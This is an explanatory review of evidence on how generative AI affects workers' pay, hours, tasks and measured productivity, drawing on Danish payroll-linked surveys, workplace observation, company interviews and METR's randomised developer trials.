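In November 2024, Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers to take a survey, using the digital mailbox where Danes receive official letters. The workers were in 11 occupations where chatbots could save time, including office clerks, accountants, customer support staff, legal professionals, teachers and software developers. The researchers drew workplaces at random and invited the staff in these occupations at each one, so most respondents had colleagues who also answered. An earlier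 survey, in late 2023, identified people who had started using ChatGPT within a year of its release.

Statistics Denmark picked the survey invitees from its own registers, so it could match each respondent's answers to their records without revealing their identity. The payroll register lists monthly earnings, hours and occupation for every job in the country, so the researchers did not have to rely on people's memory of what they earned before ChatGPT's release.

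About 22 per cent of the people invited completed the survey. To check whether they were unusual, the researchers randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The largest prize raised the response rate by about three percentage points, and chatbot use was almost the same at every prize level. This is some evidence that reluctant people use chatbots about as much as willing ones, although most people offered the largest prize still did not respond.

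### Comparing users with non-users

In late 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9 per cent more than people in the same occupation who neither used chatbots nor worked for an employer that encouraged their use. Other chatbot users earned about 4 per cent more than the same comparison group. These gaps existed before ChatGPT came out, so chatbots cannot have caused them.

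Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to see whether the gaps between users and non-users had grown. They compared people in the same occupation in the same month, and adjusted for age, gender and experience. For example, a user might have earned 43,600 kroner a month in November 2022 and a similar non-user 40,000, a gap of 9 per cent. If both got a 5 per cent rise over two years, the gap would still be 9 per cent. If chatbots had raised the user's pay, the gap would be wider.

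Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 2 per cent after correcting for this difference, and larger than 3 per cent without the correction. The abstract of the first version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), made a slightly stronger claim, ruling out effects above 1 per cent.

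### No change in pay or recorded hours

The researchers also found no change in hourly wages, hours or the chance of being in work when they examined each separately. When asked directly, 97.7 per cent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

A limit of 2 per cent is fairly tight, but users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working hours. The study would have detected a pay rise equal to that whole saving, but it could not rule out a rise of 1.5 per cent, or half the saving. The results therefore show that users did not receive most of the reported gain as pay, though they may have received some of it.

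The average also includes many people who rarely use chatbots. About six in ten workers had used one for their job at least once, but only about one in six did so daily. The researchers looked separately at daily users, early adopters, and people who reported better work or saving more than an hour a day. None of these groups had an unusual change in earnings. The result for daily users is the most informative, because the survey counted time savings only on days when people used a chatbot. Someone who saved 90 minutes once a week would count as a large saver, despite saving less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

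Reported savings were smaller in the occupations that do the most routine computer work than in marketing and software.

| Occupation | Users who saved any time | Working hours saved per user | Users with higher job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 68.9% | 2.2% | 18.5% |
| Accountants | 70.9% | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| Customer support | 72.3% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Teachers | 63.7% | 0.7% | 13.2% |
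| Software developers | 83.8% | 5.6% | 30.5% |
| Marketing professionals | 89.8% | 6.1% | 28.9% |
| All 11 occupations | 75.6% | 3.0% | 20.0% |

The accountants' saving of 1.6 per cent is about 38 minutes in a 40-hour week, far less than Choi and Xie's survey suggested. The accountants in that survey mostly used specialised accounting software, whereas about 80 per cent of the Danish chatbot users had used ChatGPT.

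#### Why pay might not respond

Pay often adjusts slowly, so two years may be too short to show an effect. Humlum and Vestergaard respond that most workers in their study negotiate with their employer every year, and that pay varies a lot between similar people. Pay also changed no more for software developers, who mostly bargain individually, than for teachers, whose pay is set by central agreements, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise. Early adopters had used chatbots for at least a full year when the records end, but someone who started in the summer of 2024 might not have had a pay review by then.

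The researchers also suggest that workers may accept the same pay because chatbots make their jobs easier or more engaging. If so, job quality would improve without showing up in payroll records. People may also overestimate how much time they save.

Workers choose whether to use a chatbot, and ambitious ones may be both more likely to try one and more likely to get a raise. Comparing each worker with their own past removes differences between workers that stay constant over time. The researchers also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with all the others, since workers have less control over their employer's policy than over their own habits, and again found no effect on earnings. This second comparison is less sensitive, because encouragement raised the share of users by only 36 percentage points. If chatbots raised each user's pay by 3 per cent, the two groups' average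 pay would differ by only about 1 per cent.

Chatbots could also have changed pay for users and non-users alike, which comparing the two groups would miss. The researchers think this is unlikely because the 11 occupations together kept a steady 20 per cent of all hours worked in Denmark and a similarly stable share of earnings.

#### What payroll hours leave out

Payroll records accurately show what employers pay for, but not how long or how hard salaried people work. If an office clerk finishes at three instead of four, or starts answering email at night, her recorded hours will probably stay the same. The study therefore cannot rule out that workers rested more or did more unpaid work.

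The researchers also did not measure output. Their financial records on firms ended in 2022, before chatbots arrived, so the lack of change in pay and hours does not show whether users produced more.

### New tasks and what they involve

Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory predicts that technology creates tasks as well as removing them, and the Danish survey is one of the few with questions about this. Where employers took no initiative on chatbots, about 8 per cent of users reported new types of task because of the chatbots. The figure was about 17 per cent where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots or trained staff.

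Chatbot use is also more common in workplaces that support it, so the difference in new tasks is larger among all workers than among chatbot users alone. Where employers took no initiative, 41 per cent of workers had used a chatbot, and about 3 per cent of all workers had both used one and gained new tasks. Where employers did all three things, these figures were 93 per cent and about 17 per cent.

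Respondents described their new tasks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the ones that involved AI into three groups:

- About two-fifths involved producing something with AI, such as a first draft, ideas or a summary of data. Office clerks, for example, drafted routine emails and letters with it.
- About a third involved oversight. Accountants checked AI-generated financial reports, clerks made sure that nobody gave confidential information to a chatbot, and teachers looked for homework that AI had written.
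- About a quarter involved fitting AI into the way people work. Customer support staff, for example, fed a chatbot new questions and answers from cases they had resolved.

Some of these tasks are new only in a loose sense. A clerk who drafts letters with a chatbot is still writing letters, whereas no one would need to check AI's work or maintain a support chatbot without AI. Some people had also used the time they freed to take on new tasks that did not involve AI.

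The survey asked whether chatbots had increased people's workload, and "new types of job tasks" was one of the possible answers. Someone whose tasks had changed but whose workload had not might have answered no, so the figures for new tasks may be too low. They also count people rather than hours, so a clerk who spends ten minutes a week checking drafts counts the same as one who spends a day.

About 4 per cent of workers who did not use chatbots also reported extra work because of them. Among teachers who had never used one, 10 per cent reported extra work, mostly because their students used chatbots. Surveys that measure AI's effects only on users miss this work.

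#### Where people expect saved time to go

Of the users who saved time, 85 per cent said they spent it on other tasks, 29 per cent on more of the same task, and only 7 per cent on more breaks and 6 per cent on more leisure. They could choose several answers. In Korea, by contrast, users seemed to spend about a third of their saved time on rest.

The difference is partly because the Danish question asked what people expected to do if a chatbot saved them time, not what they had done. Workers may well intend to start another task and then take a longer break, and some may not want to admit to resting. The 85 per cent figure is therefore better evidence of people's intentions than of how their working day had changed.

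People who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks, which gives some support to the idea that saved time turns into different work. But people enthusiastic about AI may report more savings and more new tasks.

### Moves into better-paid occupations

In the payroll records, users and non-users differed clearly only in their occupations. The researchers took each person's occupation in December 2024 and traced how much they had worked in it since before ChatGPT's release. Users' work in that occupation had grown by about 4 per cent of a full-time job more than non-users', roughly what would happen if four more in every hundred users had moved into a new occupation. The difference was clearest among IT support staff and, to a lesser extent, office clerks, who have more freedom to choose their tools and do not need a formal qualification.

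AI may have helped these people do jobs they previously lacked the expertise for, which would fit the finding that novices in customer support gain the most from it. But people who have just changed jobs may instead turn to a chatbot because the work is unfamiliar. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the survey cannot separate these explanations.

The earnings of users who changed occupation grew 12 percentage points faster than the average for everyone employed in Denmark. About 3 points of this came from moving into occupations with higher average pay. However, most people in the comparison group had stayed in the same occupation, and people often change jobs because the new one pays more. A fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation.

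These users also moved into occupations where chatbots were more useful, but this pattern partly reflects the sample. The researchers invited only people who were already in one of the 11 highly exposed occupations by June 2024, so someone who had left accounting for a job with little exposure to AI would not have received the survey.

### What employer encouragement does

About 43 per cent of the workers said their employer encouraged chatbots, and 6 per cent said it banned them. Policies differed considerably between otherwise similar firms. Encouragement alone was associated with an increase from 41 to 76 per cent in the share of workers who had ever used a chatbot, and from 7 to 18 per cent in the share who used one daily.

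Encouraged users also reported more benefits, but enthusiasts may be more likely both to notice encouragement and to report benefits. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using what each person's colleagues said about the employer's policy. The table shows the effect of encouragement in percentage points.

| Outcome | Worker's own report of encouragement | Colleagues' reports |
|---|---|---|
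| Had used a chatbot at work | 36 | 73 |
| Users who saved time | 10 | 5 (unclear) |
| Users whose work improved | 12 | 8 |
| Users with higher job satisfaction | 7 | 4 (unclear) |
| Users with new types of task | 5 | 11 |

When encouragement is measured from colleagues' reports, its effects on time saved and satisfaction fall by half and could be due to chance, while its effects on use and new tasks roughly double. Encouragement across a workplace therefore seems to get more people using chatbots and change what they do, but the evidence that it makes them more satisfied is weak. One reason for the weaker effects may be that encouragement brings in people who have less use for a chatbot, lowering the average benefit among users even if each person benefits more than before.

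Training and company chatbots did not raise reported benefits by themselves. Users whose employer offered only training were about 6 percentage points less likely to report saving time than users whose employer did nothing. The researchers suggest that employers may offer such training to prevent misuse. The training was also associated with more new tasks, particularly in ethics and compliance.

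### Evidence since 2024

The survey and the payroll records both end in late 2024, and AI use in Denmark has grown quickly since then. The share of Danes using generative AI professionally rose from just under 24 per cent in October 2023 to just over 56 per cent in December 2025, according to *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026). Humlum and Vestergaard's study also predates the widespread use of AI agents, and they present their findings as an account of an early stage.

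They found no sign that encouraging chatbot use had changed how many people workplaces employed. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a later study by economists at Denmark's central bank, reached a different result. It followed firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and compared each one with its earlier employment trend. Relative to firms that did not use AI, employment was about 6 per cent below that trend after two years and 11 per cent below by late 2025. The whole decline came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff, which hired fewer people rather than laying people off. It was larger in occupations exposed to AI (25 per cent) than in others (7 per cent).

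The longer period cannot fully explain the disagreement, because the gap was already 6 per cent around the time the earlier study ended. The two studies also group employers differently. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces by whether staff felt encouraged to use chatbots, and many workplaces without encouragement also had chatbot users. Bonin and colleagues compared firms by whether they reported using AI. They do not claim that AI caused the decline, since a firm that decides to stay small may adopt AI as part of the same plan.

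Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler also found no change in wages. In *Prompting Change*, their slides from June 2026, they note that this is partly a result of their method, which compares firms with one another. Firms compete for the same workers, so if AI made bookkeepers more or less valuable, pay would tend to change at all firms, including those without AI, and the change would not show up in the comparison.

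## Workplace observation and interviews

Researchers who spend time in a workplace can see people working through lunch, which payroll records and surveys can easily miss because the time is unpaid and few people remember it a month later. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied an American technology company with about 200 employees. They found that people with AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and worked during more of the day, often without being asked. Researchers at MIT interviewed people at larger companies in other industries, where AI took over some tedious tasks and staff supervised it. Whether that improved their jobs depended largely on their employers.

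### Eight months at a technology company

Ranganathan and Ye did their fieldwork from April to December 2025. They observed staff on site two days a week and interviewed about forty people in engineering, product, design and operations, according to Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* The company gave employees broad access to AI tools but did not require anyone to use them.

Ye told Laura Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, that she and Ranganathan had started without a hypothesis about whether AI reduces work. Ye attended meetings, watched how people moved between tasks, and asked them what they now attempted that they would not have tried before. She and Ranganathan published their findings in *Harvard Business Review* while the research was still in progress. They describe three ways AI intensified work.

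#### A wider range of tasks

People began doing work that someone else used to do, or that nobody would have attempted. For example, an operations manager who needs a tool for tracking orders might once have asked an engineer to build it and waited. With AI, she can build a rough version herself in an afternoon. She may enjoy building it, but she also has to fix it when it breaks.

Each new task can seem small compared with the time AI saves. If an administrator saves two hours a week and takes on three new weekly tasks of 45 minutes each, she works 15 minutes a week longer than before.

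Staff at Anthropic have reported a similar expansion. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. They reported using its AI system, Claude, in 59 per cent of their work and estimated that they would not otherwise have done 27 per cent of that work, which suggests that about 16 per cent of all their work was extra. They also reported spending slightly less time on most types of task but producing considerably more. Software engineers at an AI company are unusual, so the 16 per cent is a poor guide to other offices, but the survey does show how people can save time on existing tasks without working a shorter week.

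#### Work during breaks and evenings

AI also made tasks easier to start, so work spread into lunch breaks, the minutes before meetings, and evenings. Starting a report at nine in the evening used to mean finding the documents and writing from scratch, so there was good reason to wait until morning. Sending a prompt takes a minute and may hardly feel like work, but once the draft arrives, it is tempting to read it and ask for changes.

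A worker can save an hour during the day and still get less rest. The extra work comes in pieces too small to put on a timesheet, and a manager may never know about it.

#### Several tasks at once

People also left AI running in the background while they reviewed code, drafted documents or attended meetings. Some ran several AI agents at once. While one agent was busy, they started or checked something else, so they lost some of the natural pauses in the day.

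Counting the minutes people spend instructing and checking AI misses the effort of remembering what each agent is doing and switching between agents. Ye thinks constant switching and too little recovery can impair people's judgement over the long term and lead to more errors, but she and Ranganathan have not published measurements of errors.

#### How extra effort becomes normal

Ye describes a cycle in which people produce more because AI makes it possible, others come to expect it, and the extra effort becomes the standard without any order from a manager. Someone who goes back to their old pace may then seem to be falling behind. People at this company often started more work, whereas Gans's focus mechanism predicts that they would do their remaining work more carefully.

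Many people liked working with AI at first. They talked about momentum and new abilities when describing particular moments, but some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off when they looked back on their work as a whole. A questionnaire given right after a task would probably have recorded mainly the enthusiasm, as Noy and Zhang's did.

Ranganathan and Ye suggest that employers build in short pauses before big decisions, let people deal with AI output in batches, and protect time for talking to colleagues. They based these suggestions on their observations, but it is unknown whether the changes would work.

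### Routine work at larger companies

Armstrong and Shah's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes research that they and their MIT colleagues did between 2023 and 2025. They studied more than 20 companies, most of them large and well established, in health care and life sciences; retail; finance, insurance and real estate; and manufacturing. They also met with more than 50 organisations. Google and the Siegel Family Endowment helped fund the research.

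Many companies used AI to address what Armstrong and Shah call the bottleneck problem, in which skilled staff spend too much time on frequent, tedious tasks that vary too much for older software to handle. The table lists some uses that companies tried or planned.

| Workplace | Task | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Answering patients' online messages | Drafts a reply | Edit the reply |
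| Online shops | Writing product titles and descriptions | Drafts the text | Review it |
| Human resources departments | Answering common questions from staff | Answers simple questions | Answer the harder ones |
| Legal departments | Comparing clauses across many documents | Finds and summarises the clauses | Review the results |

Some companies combined AI with older automation. At one technology company, a language model identified what each customer was asking, and a software robot then sent a fixed reply. The company did not let the model write the replies because staff could not predict exactly what it would produce.

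#### From doing to supervising

In most of these uses, people switched from doing a task to checking how AI did it. Armstrong and Shah point out that supervising automated systems can be a good or a bad job. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid and sometimes intense work, while people who watch over factory machines often earn less, and employers struggle to fill their jobs.

Office work could become duller for someone who approves routine drafts all day, or more interesting for someone who investigates the cases AI cannot handle. Investigating those cases usually takes more expertise. A new employee who has never assembled a drug approval application, for example, may not notice that an AI draft has left out something important.

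#### What managers did

The AI projects that lasted usually addressed a problem people already wanted to solve. Nurses at one hospital system often got home late because handing patients over to the next shift took so long. The hospital introduced an AI tool that summarised patient notes to shorten handovers and avoid medical errors. Other organisations met resistance when they tried to use AI for tasks their staff enjoyed.

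Some employers also let people decide how to use AI. One insurance company gave staff a secure chatbot and a ten-minute tutorial, and thousands were soon using it. Armstrong and Shah think this freedom can improve jobs, because people can ignore the tool when they don't trust it. But none of the companies had found a way to measure how much such tools were worth to the business.

Testing AI on the most successful staff could backfire. A real estate company first tested it on its best brokers, who already had the contacts and knowledge that less experienced brokers lacked. The company later recognised that it needed different tools for different groups.

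AI could also make work lonelier. One finance organisation worried that its teams had been collaborating less since they started using AI. Armstrong and Shah suggest one possible reason. Preparing a proposal used to involve asking several colleagues for information, which took time but helped them learn from one another. If AI gathers the information, one person can write the proposal alone, and may enjoy it less.

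These findings mostly come from managers and the people in charge of AI, who can describe which tasks changed but may not know whether their staff send prompts at lunch. The researchers compared the interviews with a large survey of workers, but the survey dates from late 2023, before most of these tools were in regular use. The lack of reports of longer workdays is therefore weak evidence that workdays stayed the same length.

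#### Who gets the saved time

More recent interviews suggest that workers and managers sometimes disagree about who should benefit. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The Chinese news site Huxiu summarises the results in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Of the AI uses for which people described a clear benefit, 55 per cent increased the company's output or improved its products, and 19 per cent cut costs. Only 7 per cent benefited workers directly, mostly by removing tedious work, and 1 per cent gave them more rest.

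These percentages count uses of AI, not hours, so they don't show how much of the saved time workers kept. One executive discovered that employees were not reporting the ten hours a week that AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

Other managers tried to claim the time AI saved. One company introduced an AI tool for approving documents and hoped each employee would review twice as many. Some took two minutes per document and others more than ten. Managers struggled to persuade reviewers to accept double the workload and considered offering gift cards. In another case, a supervisor began each day with an AI-generated report on employees' workloads and errors, and could ask an employee why their pace had dropped during a particular hour. Such close monitoring reduces autonomy, even if AI has made the work easier.

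A construction company shared the benefit more evenly. A project manager used to phone every building site each morning and write a daily report for clients. An AI agent now does both, and the manager spends more time discussing important problems with clients.

### When one person's saving costs a colleague time

Some people Anthropic interviewed complained about "Claude grenades", long AI-written texts that colleagues had to decipher. A few heavy users sent the IT team seven pages of instructions or used Claude to email the whole company. One irritated colleague said in a group chat that they would not read AI-written emails. Huxiu also describes a chief investment officer who found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. Poor AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the real effort to someone else is often called "workslop".

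If AI saves someone 20 minutes on a message but each reader needs five extra minutes to find the point, the organisation saves ten minutes with two readers, breaks even with four and loses more than two hours with thirty. In every case, the sender could truthfully report saving 20 minutes. Lijo's hypothetical analyst left others to deal with wrong figures, but a message can waste colleagues' time even if everything in it is correct.

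AI can also create extra work for the person using it. Some Anthropic engineers spent much more time on certain tasks because they had to fix Claude's code or work out how it functioned. The company's later study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), estimates that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Employees instead build tools to keep track of agents' work, which is a new kind of routine computer work.

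Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic happen because an agent is waiting for a person. This explains why supervising agents could be tiring, but the figure measures delays rather than fatigue. Anthropic sells Claude, and its staff use agents far more than most office workers do.

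### What observation can show

Ranganathan and Ye's method is good for learning how one change leads to another. A software log might record that someone sent a prompt at nine in the evening, but not whether they were worried about a deadline or had just had an idea they liked. By talking to the same people over several months, researchers can also learn whether enthusiasm came before exhaustion and what people gave up to make room for new tasks.

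The study covered only one company, so it cannot show how common the pattern is. It also cannot show how many hours AI added, and it had no similar company without AI for comparison. People might have become busier in 2025 anyway, for example because of a product launch, and blamed AI because it was the most obvious change. Ye could watch people skip breaks at the office, but her evidence about their evenings at home comes largely from what they told her.

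Larger datasets do not necessarily show whether AI increases working time. ActivTrak, which sells software for monitoring work, analysed 9,140 knowledge workers and found that AI users' workdays spanned up to 90 minutes longer, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026). But people with long days may be more likely to try AI, and a workday's span can grow because of longer breaks, without any increase in working time.

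### Why a randomised trial found less evening work

Dillon and colleagues found in a randomised trial that Microsoft's AI assistant slightly reduced email outside regular hours. Their evidence about cause and effect is much stronger than that from observation and interviews, but the situation they studied differs in several ways.

The trial involved office workers at large firms. Staff at a small technology company may have more freedom to invent new projects, and they almost always have another feature to build, whereas someone whose main job is answering requests can run out of them.

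The tools also differed. In 2023 and 2024, Microsoft's assistant mainly helped people read and answer messages, and workers had little reason to continue once they had finished their email. By 2025, people could give an agent a task before dinner and check the result afterwards. Participants in the trial also had few close colleagues with the assistant, so their teams had little chance to start expecting more from everyone.

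Pressure to perform may affect workers as much as AI does. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta* reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic employees work more than 90 hours a week during major development pushes. Companies racing to release products would probably demand long hours even without AI, and their staff may be quicker to fill any time it saves with more work.

The trial measured evening work only by email, not by prompts sent to a chatbot, so the two studies' findings could both be true of the same person.

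## Why measurements of time saved and productivity disagree

Studies of AI at work disagree partly because they use different methods, each with its own typical errors. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, puts productivity gains at 20 to 60 per cent in controlled experiments and 15 to 30 per cent in workplace experiments. Observational studies generally found smaller gains. More than 70 per cent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which suit AI.

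Surveys usually overstate the time AI saves, because people misjudge how fast they work with it and count tasks they would never have done by hand. Some recent trials probably understate it, because the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it.

### Feeling faster while working more slowly

The best-known evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their speed comes from a randomised trial of programmers by METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, which used AI tools from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned,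 with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI.

The software developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. In fact, tasks took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. Outside experts also wrongly predicted a reduction, with economists expecting 39 per cent and machine learning researchers 38 per cent.

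The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, and their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also recorded their working time after each task. But they could not observe how long a task done with AI would have taken without it, or the reverse. The trial provided that comparison by averaging over many tasks.

Screen recordings suggest that the extra time went to writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. Developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they used AI. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have assumed it was also faster, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

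The 19 per cent slowdown is now dated. It applied to early-2025 tools and to very large projects that the developers knew extremely well, and with only 16 people the range of uncertainty ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The gap between felt and measured speed has since appeared in simpler work. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), 1,237 people did or imagined doing simple mental tasks. They expected to be much faster with AI, but their actual times with and without it did not differ. They did not make the same mistake when imagining help from another person.

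*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports an expected time of 43 seconds with AI and an actual time of 86. AI also saved less effort than people expected, but it did save some. Similarly, doctors at UCLA who used one of the AI scribes reported a lighter task load but saved no measurable time. Less effort improves a job, but a survey with questions only about minutes will record it as time saved.

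No standard correction exists for this error. METR's gap of about 40 percentage points comes from one small trial, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from every survey's estimate. Researchers can avoid the problem by timing the work, comparing it with a control group, and asking about effort in a separate question.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they do not trust the results.

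METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with a range from 38 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer, and by 4 per cent for the new developers, with a range from 15 per cent shorter to 9 per cent longer. METR writes reductions in time as negative numbers, which can be confusing. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the returning developers' result as essentially unchanged, although the earlier result was a slowdown and the new one is a probable speed-up.

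The true saving was probably larger than the trial measured. By late 2025, many developers used agents that could carry out a whole programming task, and an increasing share of them did not want to do half their work without AI, as the trial required. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with working without AI.

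Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take five hours each by hand and four and a half with AI. The other two take twenty hours each by hand and two with AI. Across all ten, AI cuts the time from 80 hours to 40, a saving of 50 per cent. If she keeps the two longer tasks out of the trial, researchers record a cut from 40 hours to 36, a saving of 10 per cent.

Agents also made time harder to measure. A developer may work on something else while an agent runs, and an office worker may answer email while an agent prepares a report, so it is unclear which task those minutes should count toward.

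*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports a pilot from November 2026 in which nobody had to give up AI. Researchers randomly assigned participants to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of their own working time to make the same program run faster. Participants with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. An employer could compare an assistant with an agent in the same way, but this method cannot measure how much time either saves compared with no AI.

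### Who takes part and who answers

Volunteers for an AI trial tend to like AI, which usually pushes estimates up. Surveys have the same problem. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied their lottery prizes, which is a good check on this bias.

Some participants also drop out of the results after random assignment. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) asked 50 product designers and 50 product managers to make three set changes to an app's design. Half could use Figma Make, an AI design tool. Among people who completed the tasks, those with the tool took about 20 per cent less time, but people who complete a task are no longer a random group. The tool would look faster than it is if it left some people stuck, because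 the average would exclude them, and slower than it is if it helped slow workers finish who would otherwise have given up. Reporting how many people finished in each group, and counting the time of those who did not, would show which of these happened.

### Tasks nobody would have done by hand

Many surveys ask people to imagine doing last week's work without AI, but AI changes which work people choose to do. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, she writes four documents and makes four program changes a day, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for program changes, so she now makes eight a day and still writes four documents.

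With AI, her old day's work would take six hours instead of eight, so she is 33 per cent faster at it. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, so she is 50 per cent faster at that. The gain in value lies between the two, because the extra program changes are worth something, but less than the four hours of her day they would have taken without AI.

The gap widens as AI gets faster. In a second example, a program change takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI. The table uses METR's illustrative assumption that the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of program changes.

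| What the comparison measures | AI halves the time for program changes | AI cuts it to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on the old mix of tasks | 33% higher | 67% higher |
| Value of the day's work | 41% higher | 124% higher |
| Speed on the new mix of tasks | 50% higher | 200% higher |

METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive chart that nobody needed. The Department for Business and Trade subtracted work that officials would not have done without Copilot. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers how much longer "the same amount of work" would have taken without AI. That work includes tasks people would not otherwise have done, so the resulting figures are likely to exceed the gain in value even if everyone answers accurately.

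In METR's own survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but harder to judge. METR could examine the public work of two out of seven respondents who had given especially high answers, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

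Some researchers have AI estimate how long work would have taken without it. In a prototype from METR (2026), an AI model read 5,305 records of programming sessions by seven METR staff and judged how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer by hand. The implied speed-ups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. Epoch AI had AI models judge the work of 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models estimated that on 8 per cent of the days when someone contributed in the second quarter of 2026, the work would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

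Researchers can avoid the problem by listing the tasks before assigning access to AI, as METR did in 2025. But this keeps the old mix of tasks, so it misses the value of new work that AI makes possible.

### Minutes multiplied by wages

Employers often put a monetary value on saved time. If 1,000 staff who each cost £24 an hour say they save 20 minutes a day, the value comes to £1.76 million over 220 working days. But the employer still pays the same salaries. The £1.76 million is the cost of the saved minutes, and it equals a productivity gain only if staff fill them with work worth as much as their pay. Suh and Oh's survey in Korea found almost no link between the time workers saved and the change in their output, though both figures were workers' own estimates.

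This error usually makes AI look more productive than it is, but it can also make AI look less productive. If a manager uses the 20 minutes to check a contract more carefully, the benefit may never appear in any record.

Counting output helps only if the count measures something useful. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, even though the tasks took longer. A study that counted lines would have reported a large gain. Similarly, counting emails would make someone who splits one long email into three look more productive.

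Doing more of one kind of work also does not necessarily increase the final output by the same proportion. METR (2026) points out that when a researcher produces eight times as much code, the gain in research depends on how much code matters and whether it can replace other work, such as thinking and running experiments. Likewise, an office that drafts contracts eight times as fast will not issue eight times as many if legal checks and approval take as long as before.

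To estimate the effect on a whole job, researchers also need to know how much time each task takes, and they often guess. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. By a common method, AI could help with 44 per cent of their tasks, mostly records and treatment plans, but those tasks take only about 16 per cent of their working time. Weighting tasks by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations on a widely cited list of those most exposed to AI, and moved the top of the list away from clerical work towards analytical jobs. These figures are also estimates, based partly on AI models' rankings of which tasks take longer, so workers' time diaries would be a useful check.

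### Colleagues in the control group

If a trial gives AI to some members of a team and this affects the others, the control group no longer shows what would have happened without AI.

Suppose one worker saves 60 minutes a day with AI, but her longer messages give a colleague in the control group 20 minutes of extra reading. Researchers comparing the two would find a difference of 80 minutes, although the pair has saved only 40. If her AI-written meeting notes instead save the colleague 20 minutes, the researchers would find a difference of 40 minutes, although the pair has saved 80. The comparison can therefore overstate or understate the total time saved, and the error is largest in teams that work closely together.

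*Vibe Coding* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 software developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but the time spent reviewing their work, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data have no randomly chosen control group, so changes other than AI use may have contributed.

A better study design gives the tool to whole teams chosen at random and measures everyone in them, including the people who receive the work. It needs many more participants, because people in the same team tend to have similar results, so each team counts for little more than one observation.

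### Short trials and new habits

Novelty and inexperience skew the results of trials lasting a few weeks in opposite directions. A new tool is exciting, which raises satisfaction for a while, as it did in Noy and Zhang's experiment. People also need time to learn the tool, so early measurements underestimate its savings. Participants in the Figma trial had five minutes to read an introduction to the tool, so the result is weak evidence of what practised users would save. However, practice does not always help quickly, as Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the main AI tool in their trial.

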